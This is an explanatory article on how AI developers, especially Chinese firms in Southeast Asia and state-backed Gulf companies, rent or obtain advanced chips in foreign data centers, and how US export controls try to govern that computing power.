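# Foreign data centers for AI training and the governance of computing power

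## Chips, data centers and cloud rental: the basics

Foreign data centers for AI training are data centers outside an AI developer's own country whose computing power it uses, usually by renting it over a network. The chips may be in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a developer from a third. Much of the debate about these sites concerns Southeast Asia and the Gulf. They are awkward for governments because export controls, the main tool the United States has used to try to decide who may train advanced AI, were developed for goods that cross borders. When a developer rents a chip abroad, the chip stays in place, and the developer sends instructions and receives results over the network.

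### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many of them at once. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are the best-known examples, and Google and Amazon design their own. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a release price of about $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

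A model is a file of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights. The developer runs the model on a huge body of text or other data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps until the improvement is no longer worth the cost. In inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the model answers its users. A single answer takes very little computing power, but a popular product answers millions of people, so the total is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training.

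Training and inference also differ in timing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, treats inference as a continuous load and training as an episodic one, in which a cluster runs at full capacity for weeks or months and then sits idle or switches to inference. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator can switch between them without moving any hardware.

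Training requires a cluster, meaning many accelerators joined by fast links so that they can work on one task. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. (ChinaTalk suspects that the true figure is higher.) That would take one chip 318 years, or 2,000 chips 58 days if they lost no time coordinating. The run was small by the standards of the largest developers.

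To divide the work of training a model, a developer gives each chip a share of the data, a share of the model, or both. At the end of every step, which lasts only seconds, the chips have to combine their results before they can start the next one. Over an ordinary internet connection, they would spend most of the run waiting for each other, so developers put them in one place and connect them with special networking. These sites have become very big. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since the first version of Colossus opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

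A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because newer chips and better methods overtake them. Once runs reach that length, developers need more or better chips to keep increasing the computing power used in training. They can also split a run across several data centers, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do this more as single sites run short of electricity.

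### FLOP, H100-equivalents and TPP

Three units come up constantly, and they measure different things.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the largest known run according to a list of findings from Epoch AI. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need nearly 16,000 years for that run. Colossus would need 29 days at its theoretical peak. No real cluster reaches its peak, and at 40% of peak the run would take a little over ten weeks.

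The H100-equivalent is a unit for measuring stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform on paper by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes it easy to add up different kinds of chips, but it ignores memory and networking. As a result, 100,000 H100-equivalents spread across fifty small sites count the same as 100,000 in one cluster, although only the cluster is suited to a very large training run.

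US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its TPP is nearly the same whichever format the manufacturer advertises. In October 2023 the United States set its main control threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, according to a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Without the lower thresholds, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match one controlled chip. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the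 H20, specifically to comply with the thresholds, as the think tank IFP notes.

### From the designer to the tenant

Nvidia designs chips but outsources their manufacture. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD. The fast memory they use comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers, especially ASML in the Netherlands, the only producer of the most advanced lithography machines. Server makers mount the finished accelerators, often eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors and networking gear.

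From this point on, the chain consists more of contracts than of manufacturing. An owner buys the servers. An operator runs the data center, including its power, cooling and network connections, and controls physical access. A cloud reseller may buy capacity in bulk and resell it in smaller portions. The tenant is the company that logs in and trains a model. The table follows one hypothetical batch of chips along the chain.

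| Link | What the company does | Its country in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Draws up the chip and sells it | United States |
| Manufacturer | Fabricates the chip | Taiwan |
| Server maker | Builds the chips into servers | Mexico |
| Owner | Buys the servers and holds title to them | Singapore |
| Operator | Runs the data center | Malaysia |
| Reseller | Buys capacity in bulk and sells it on | United Kingdom |
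| Tenant | Trains a model over the network | China |

Real chains are often shorter. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each own servers, operate data centers and rent out the computing power. Chains can also be longer, since the tenant on the contract may be a subsidiary whose parent is in yet another country.

Leading American AI developers rent chips, so renting is not suspicious in itself. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest users of AI chips, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even Google, which owns an enormous number of chips, rents some capacity from SpaceX.

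### Buying, leasing and renting by the hour

A developer can get computing power in several ways, which give it very different degrees of control. If it buys chips, it takes possession of them and can move, resell or lend them. The seller has little say over them after delivery.

A lease of a whole data center typically runs for years. The tenant has the site, or a hall of it, to itself, and may send its own engineers to manage the machines. Title to the chips stays with the landlord, but in day-to-day use the arrangement is close to ownership. (Some tenants lease only the building and its power supply and bring their own servers. As far as the chips are concerned, they are buyers.)

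In the familiar cloud service, a customer opens an account, picks a number of chips and pays by the hour. In a 2022 post listed in the *‘AI hardware’ directory*, the US cloud company CoreWeave advertised H100s from $2.23 an hour. At that price, now old, a customer would have to rent one chip around the clock for about 21 months before the bill reached the chip's purchase price, and a run with as many chip-hours as DeepSeek disclosed for V3 would cost some $6.2 million. For serious training, hourly rental becomes more like a lease, because thousands of linked chips are rarely free on demand and developers reserve them for months ahead.

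US law long treated buying and renting advanced chips very differently. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, the rules restricted sales of these chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centers outside China until a rule of November 2026 limited that too.

### Why governments took hold of compute

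Compute here means computing power for AI. Most later work on how governments can use compute to steer AI relies on the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). They credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to point to compute's importance. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is out. People have civil liberties and are hard to count usefully. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties that more or less follow from this.

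Large clusters are detectable. By one calculation, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much power is difficult to hide. Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. The supply chain is concentrated, with TSMC and ASML as the main bottlenecks, so a government with influence over a few companies can affect global supply.

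AI chip production is still concentrated. Nearly all the AI chips sold in 2025 passed through TSMC, apart from the roughly 6% that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei, which has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain. Detectability is more limited, because a satellite image shows a building and perhaps its cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside are working on. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and add that most large data centers house general-purpose hardware.

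Another objection is that compute may matter less as methods improve. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by Egan of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If that is right, a government that restricts compute can delay a rival's access to a particular capability but cannot prevent it permanently. Egan still defends compute as a policy tool because the most advanced models keep requiring more of it. Together, these claims imply that governments can use compute to influence who works at the frontier, but that it is a poor tool for containing capabilities that were at the frontier two or three years ago.

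For foreign data centers, the key property of compute is excludability. A developer who rents compute abroad can still be shut out, but by whoever possesses the chips. In the invented case above, that is an operator in Malaysia acting for an owner in Singapore. The US government had its best opportunity to control access when the chips left the supply chain. Every later decision about who may log in belongs to companies that answer first to other governments.

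Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, tightened the limits a year later. New restrictions on the H20 chip followed in April 2025. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then eased the policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

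### Who, where and for what

To oversee a training run on rented chips, a government has to establish who the customer is, where the chips are and what the customer is doing with them. It has to check each separately, because one answer does not establish the others. Pilz and colleagues caution that the location of an AI supercomputer does not determine who uses it, and Sastry and colleagues make the same point about ownership. The customer that matters is the company that ultimately controls the tenant, which may be several subsidiaries away from the name on the invoice. The government also needs the chips' current location, and an export license records only where they were supposed to go. Use is the hardest to see from outside, because a cluster that served chatbot users last month can be training a new model this month at the same address, with the same owner and tenant.

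## How Chinese developers train on US chips in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia already had a data center industry, with Singapore as its hub, before Chinese developers sought Nvidia chips there. *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, describes Singapore as having the region's densest submarine cables and a very stable power system, but a severe shortage of land and water. Electricity also ran short. Singapore stopped issuing permits for new data centers from 2019 to 2022, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site that summarizes the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes. It has granted few since, and on strict terms. For every watt that reaches the computers, a new site may use at most 0.3 watts for cooling and other overheads.

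Demand for data centers that Singapore couldn't meet went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Data travels between Johor and Singapore in milliseconds, so a company can serve customers in Singapore from Johor. Industrial electricity in Malaysia costs at most half as much as in Singapore. CAICT also lists competitive land prices, more than 20 international submarine cables, a reliable grid, and a large English-speaking engineering workforce that costs less than Singapore's. The Malaysian government offers tax breaks and faster power connections. Johor now holds over 70% of Malaysia's data center capacity, though CAICT warns that land and power are getting scarcer in Malaysia too.

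American cloud companies also build in these places. Amazon and Oracle have each invested $6 billion along the Strait of Malacca, and Microsoft and Google $2 billion each, according to a Deutsche Welle report on the Brazilian site iG. Google's parent company announced another $15 billion in November 2026. *Sudden chill amid a boom*, in The Straits Times, reports that the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Some of the machines there run social media and online shops rather than train AI.

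American and Chinese business interests overlap, though. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Noah Tan (2026) puts US cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. He writes that much of the region's new compute will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. American companies also seek Chinese customers directly. According to iG, the Chinese internet company Tencent signed a five-year, $7 billion contract with Oracle in October 2026 for computing power equal to 100,000 modern training chips. The deal collapsed within weeks. Neither company explained why, but press reports blamed pressure from both Beijing and Washington.

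### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Johor attracted Chinese developers for training because it gave them lawful access to chips they couldn't buy. Cheap land and power don't explain the choice, since developers can find both in China. Being close to Singapore also matters little for training, because no users are waiting for an answer.

Chinese companies could buy the slower H20 until April 2025, when the US government restricted that chip too. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a November Financial Times report carried in full by The Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, and that offshore training had increased steadily since April. Chinese demand had set off a data center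 boom, particularly in Singapore and Malaysia. The Chinese companies typically leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies.

To use the best Nvidia hardware lawfully, Alibaba needed a foreign company to own it. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centers of its own in Malaysia, according to iG, but US sales restrictions apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they put the chips.

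The Financial Times named DeepSeek as an exception. People familiar with the company said that it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and trained its models in China. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help adapt its own chips for training. (The Information, a technology news site, later reported that DeepSeek was also using smuggled Nvidia chips. That would still be training inside China.)

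All of this comes from unnamed sources. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the Financial Times, Nvidia declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The report does not link any specific model to a specific data center. Its sources described a growing practice but did not say what share of training it accounts for. Noah Tan goes further, writing that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied primarily on chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models.

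A year later, the New York Times reported more specifically that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL (cited in Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The report doesn't establish what Alibaba did with the chips, because the company also uses Southeast Asian data centers to serve its cloud customers outside China.

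The Financial Times reported that Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips for training and were turning to Chinese-made chips for inference at home. They used data centers abroad both for training and for inference for overseas users. Some training had to stay in China whatever the hardware, because the big Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country. This includes adapting a model to a Chinese client's own records.

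Some large Chinese models may not depend on foreign chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on Chinese-made processors (Fortune, 2026). If the claim is true, some developers rent chips abroad to get better ones sooner, but could train large models without doing so.

Other reported rentals vary widely in size. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to Noah Tan. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in an Indonesian data center. Tan doubts that individual rentals matter much, partly because he thinks 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust a finished model with some further training)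 but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026, but 2,300 chips could train a smaller one. They would complete DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 in about 51 days even if each were no faster than the H800s that DeepSeek used, and Blackwell chips are considerably faster.

### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

The rental with the most public detail involves ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The Wall Street Journal reported on March 12, 2026 that the two were working on plans for about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, a group of investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Nvidia ranks Aolani among its top-tier cloud partners. According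 to the same article, Aolani had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, so the new plan would have expanded an existing arrangement.

Nvidia designs the chips, and Aivres, a server maker, builds them into complete systems. According to Tom's Hardware, these are NVL72 systems, cabinets that each hold 72 tightly linked chips, so 500 cabinets hold 36,000 chips. Aolani buys the cabinets from Aivres, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani would own the cabinets and run them in Malaysia, and ByteDance would pay to use them without taking delivery of any chips. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $5 million a cabinet.

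The parties' case that this was lawful depended on who owned the chips. Export rules applied to the sale from Aivres to Aolani, and Aolani was not a Chinese company. ByteDance received a service, which the rules did not then restrict. An Nvidia spokesman told the Journal that the rules allow companies to build and operate clouds outside controlled countries "by design". Aolani said that it complied with all applicable export regulations and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. If ByteDance had owned them, the deal would have been a sale of restricted chips to a company headquartered in China, and locating them in Malaysia would not have made it lawful.

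The legal owner of the hardware may not be the one in charge of it, however. An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The plan would have added $2.5 billion of servers, about 25 times as much, largely for one tenant. A company of that size would be unlikely to order them without a firm commitment from ByteDance. Aolani could still disconnect the machines, but it would lose most of its income.

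Nvidia's statement, Aolani's assurances and the $100 million figure are on the record. The number of chips, the price and the role of Aivres come from people the Journal did not name. TechNode Global notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, which described a plan and what it would cost if it went ahead. According to ServerNews' summary, DigiTimes presents the chain from Aivres through Aolani to ByteDance as already working, but the older H100 leases could explain that.

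ByteDance intended to use the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world, according to the Journal. The first purpose includes training, and the second is inference. Both are plausible, since ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and runs more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola and the video generator Seedance. There is no public data on how it would split the chips between the two.

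It would be a serious training cluster. If no time were lost to coordination between chips, it could complete the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 in a little over three days, even at the speed of the older H800. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so a run as large as Grok 4's would take about six months at 40% of peak speed. That is slow by the standards of the leading American developers, but within Epoch AI's nine-month limit. The Journal had earlier reported that ByteDance was also in talks over more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

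Such a deal now needs a US license. The November 2026 rule covers data centers that give companies headquartered in China access to more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The planned cluster has 48 times as many chips, and each is faster than an H100. Operators that already serve such tenants have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a license, or they risk restrictions on future chip exports to them.

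### What Moonshot used for Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone may download. Moonshot said the model's performance approached that of Fable, the leading model of the American developer Anthropic. People in Washington immediately wanted to know what chips Moonshot had used.

Michael Kratsios, the top technology official at the White House, responded on July 22 by publicly accusing Moonshot of obtaining servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, another Blackwell product. He wrote that Moonshot had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Acquiring the servers without a license would have broken US rules, but renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand was lawful at that point. Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to requests for comment.

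Reporting over the following days supported parts of this and complicated the rest. Three people familiar with the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which summarizes the same report, says that Moonshot had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough Blackwells alone, and that its engineers then tuned the network between separate data centers so the chips could work together. Moonshot relied heavily on the older H20 for inference.

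Bloomberg reported on July 31 that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors, to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. People close to Moonshot said they were H200s, from the generation before Blackwell. Alibaba denied that but confirmed that it rented some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. It is unclear where the chips are. The Next Web points out that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips overseas and leased the capacity to customers in China, so an agreement between two Chinese companies may still involve a data center abroad. A person familiar with Moonshot also told Bloomberg that the company had access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but didn't specify whether it rented or bought them.

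These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a developer can use H200s for one part of its work and Blackwells for another. Summaries of the Alibaba deal do differ on how Moonshot used the 20,000 chips. The Next Web writes that Moonshot trained K3 on them. Reuters, relaying the same Bloomberg report, describes them more cautiously as a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models, which could include inference. Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot has published results from tests of its low-level software on an H200. Moonshot therefore had access to at least one H200, but the tests don't show where that chip was or which chips trained the model.

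The evidence that Moonshot trained K3 in Southeast Asia is thin. Only Kratsios connected Thailand with training. He qualified his claim with "likely" and was referring to Moonshot's models in general. The anonymous source confirmed a channel through the region but not that Moonshot used it for K3.

K3 still affected US policy. On August 7 Bloomberg reported that the enforcement arm of BIS had begun a review a few days after Kratsios's post, which he had not coordinated with the Commerce Department. Officials were compiling a list of countries where black markets move Nvidia chips into China, and another of countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. The second list was an odd task for an enforcement office because remote use was not illegal, as *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. According to the same article, K3 showed that Chinese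 companies were getting access to Blackwells by completely legal means. The reporting doesn't support that claim, since nobody has established that Moonshot rented them.

Later reports about Moonshot give some idea of what it costs to rent advanced US chips in China. Financing documents that Bloomberg obtained in November describe a $64.8 million rental of 32 servers with B300 chips, also Blackwells, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350% above the US market rate, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI rented Nvidia's top chips in China, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. If the price is genuine, Chinese developers had a strong financial reason to rent chips abroad, apart from any legal reason.

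CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, and was interested in training capacity too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Nvidia has reportedly told data center customers to give Chinese companies no more than 49% of their capacity. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Reuters reported on November 12, four days before BIS issued its rule, that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity while they still could.

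## How the Gulf states obtain chips for large AI campuses

In the Gulf, the main buyers of chips are state-backed companies. They get the chips through deals between their governments and the US government, and they hope to rent much of the capacity to American companies. In Southeast Asia, by contrast, private companies buy Nvidia chips and rent many of them to Chinese developers.

The United States has restricted exports of these chips to Gulf states since October 2023. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had seen Chinese entities use third countries to obtain restricted goods, so it extended some of its restrictions to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, among others.

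The Gulf states offer money and electricity in return for chips. Projects with a combined 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the US grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for power. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) argues that competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than the cheap energy.

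The UAE doesn't have enough spare power for its plans. It used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centers used about 3. One gigawatt of AI chips at full load would use almost three times as much as those data centers, and the 5 gigawatts planned near Abu Dhabi would raise national consumption by a quarter. State companies are therefore building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock, as well as a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers.

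### G42 and Stargate UAE

G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its investments in China and its use of Chinese equipment worried US officials, and in early 2024 it said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security.

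When President Trump visited the region in May 2025, the US and the UAE reached a much larger preliminary deal. It could let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. About 100,000 a year would reportedly go to G42 and the rest to US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had just abandoned, would have allowed the UAE a third or a quarter as much computing power.

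The same visit produced two projects that people often confuse. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers on about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The Emirati company G42 builds Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the network security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. In its account of the announcement, Silicon UK doesn't state who will own the chips.

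The first 200 megawatts could power about 1,400 server cabinets, each with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, or roughly 100,000 chips in total. This estimate assumes 140 kilowatts per cabinet and leaves no power for cooling, so the real number may be lower. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of peak speed, could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in a little over two months. It could also serve users. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the campus could potentially serve roughly half the world's population, a use that involves inference rather than training.

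Al Otaiba also said that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He did not say how many. In August an executive of Khazna, the data center company building the site, described two enclosed 100-megawatt buildings with equipment on their roofs and installation under way inside. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes him as saying that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year.

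Both men have an interest in sounding confident. In October, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an article in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, described the 200 megawatts as almost finished. The National wrote the same month, however, that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything beyond it was still only planned.

The UAE has other AI systems in operation. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, says its Nvidia cluster there already runs "national workloads" for government bodies and businesses. It plans to add 28 cabinets of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026).

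### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The state controls it through the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which holds 51%, and the oil company Saudi Aramco, which acquired the other 49% on November 1, 2026. State money also finances the construction. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes loans from the National Infrastructure Fund for about 25 megawatts of chips and for substations and grid connections that could eventually support 1 gigawatt.

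Humain has announced very large targets that don't match each other well. In May 2025 Nvidia spoke of several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000. By November Humain was planning for up to 600,000 units of Nvidia hardware in three years, according to an Arabic article in Amwal, *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. Humain had also told Semafor, a news site, that it would need 400,000 chips over four years. It now aims for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, 3 by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

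Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that the US approved Humain's purchase of 35,000 Blackwell chips during the crown prince's visit to Trump in November 2025. That is less than a tenth of the 400,000 Humain expected to need. Near the end of 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced that a first shipment from Nvidia had arrived, but again did not say how many chips it contained.

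Some of this hardware is now running. At a technology fair in Riyadh that opened on August 31, 2026, Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and said government bodies and companies in the kingdom were already using it, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. AMD and Cisco announced that a separate system with AMD's MI355X chips was also running, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). None of the companies published a chip count.

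Humain's latest Nvidia order, announced in October, covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, in stages. Installation of the first 6,000 chips, all B300s, was to start in the last quarter of 2026. The other 21,000, from the Vera Rubin generation, are due from mid-2027 and still depend on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The full 84 megawatts would be about 5% of Humain's capacity target for 2027.

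| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia (Humain) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, with the 1 GW Stargate UAE as its first phase | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Licensed | No license needed for government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | 35,000 Blackwell chips approved in November 2025 |
| Delivered | First batch by May 2026, number not published | First Nvidia shipment near the end of 2025, number not published |
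| Running | First 200 MW of Stargate almost finished in October 2026; smaller systems such as Aleria's in use | Nvidia B300 and AMD MI355X systems, sizes not published |

EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain wants to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract outside investors. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a site in Neom, the planned development on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* gives the start date as the last quarter of 2027. Humain has also set aside 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for a US client it hasn't named.

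The tenants Humain has named so far don't train frontier models in Saudi Arabia. Luma AI, a California start-up that makes video models, told Semafor that it would use the kingdom as a center for inference. Humain led a $900 million investment round in Luma, so Luma's tenancy isn't entirely independent evidence of demand. Adobe is moving data-captioning work there.

Larger plans include training. According to Amwal, Elon Musk's xAI and Humain plan a site of more than 500 megawatts to train and run future versions of Grok, and Amazon is to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. Amazon says the general cloud region it first announced in 2024 will open by the end of 2026, but that project is separate and doesn't show that the 150,000 chips have arrived.

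### What the UAE's buyers have to accept

The UAE's current terms come from a BIS rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the license requirement for advanced chips but exempts approved recipients: UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are approved. It does not cap the number of chips, so Microsoft can now expand in the UAE without applying for a license for each shipment.

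The agencies' exemption doesn't extend to state-owned corporations, so G42 needs its own entry on the list. That entry expires on April 6, 2027. By then G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't specify what would make an Emirati company a US one. Presumably BIS wants the main Emirati owner of advanced chips to be subject to American law, and the deadline lets it withdraw its approval without writing a new rule.

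Another company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS weighs the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record so far.

Companies on the list that rent out chips are still subject to the export rules' controls on particular uses and users, including the November rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies. Above that threshold, G42 would need a license for the chips despite its approval.

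The rule has no requirements for the security of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced it. The November 2026 rule deleted that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). How well OpenAI's weights are protected in Abu Dhabi will therefore depend on OpenAI's own precautions, its contracts and any conditions in individual licenses. US law generally keeps those licenses confidential, so outsiders can't compare Humain's obligations with G42's.

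There is little public reporting either. The July rule doesn't require exempt companies to disclose who uses their chips or what those users train. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive US goods. That may help catch smuggling, but it doesn't cover what tenants do with the chips over a network.

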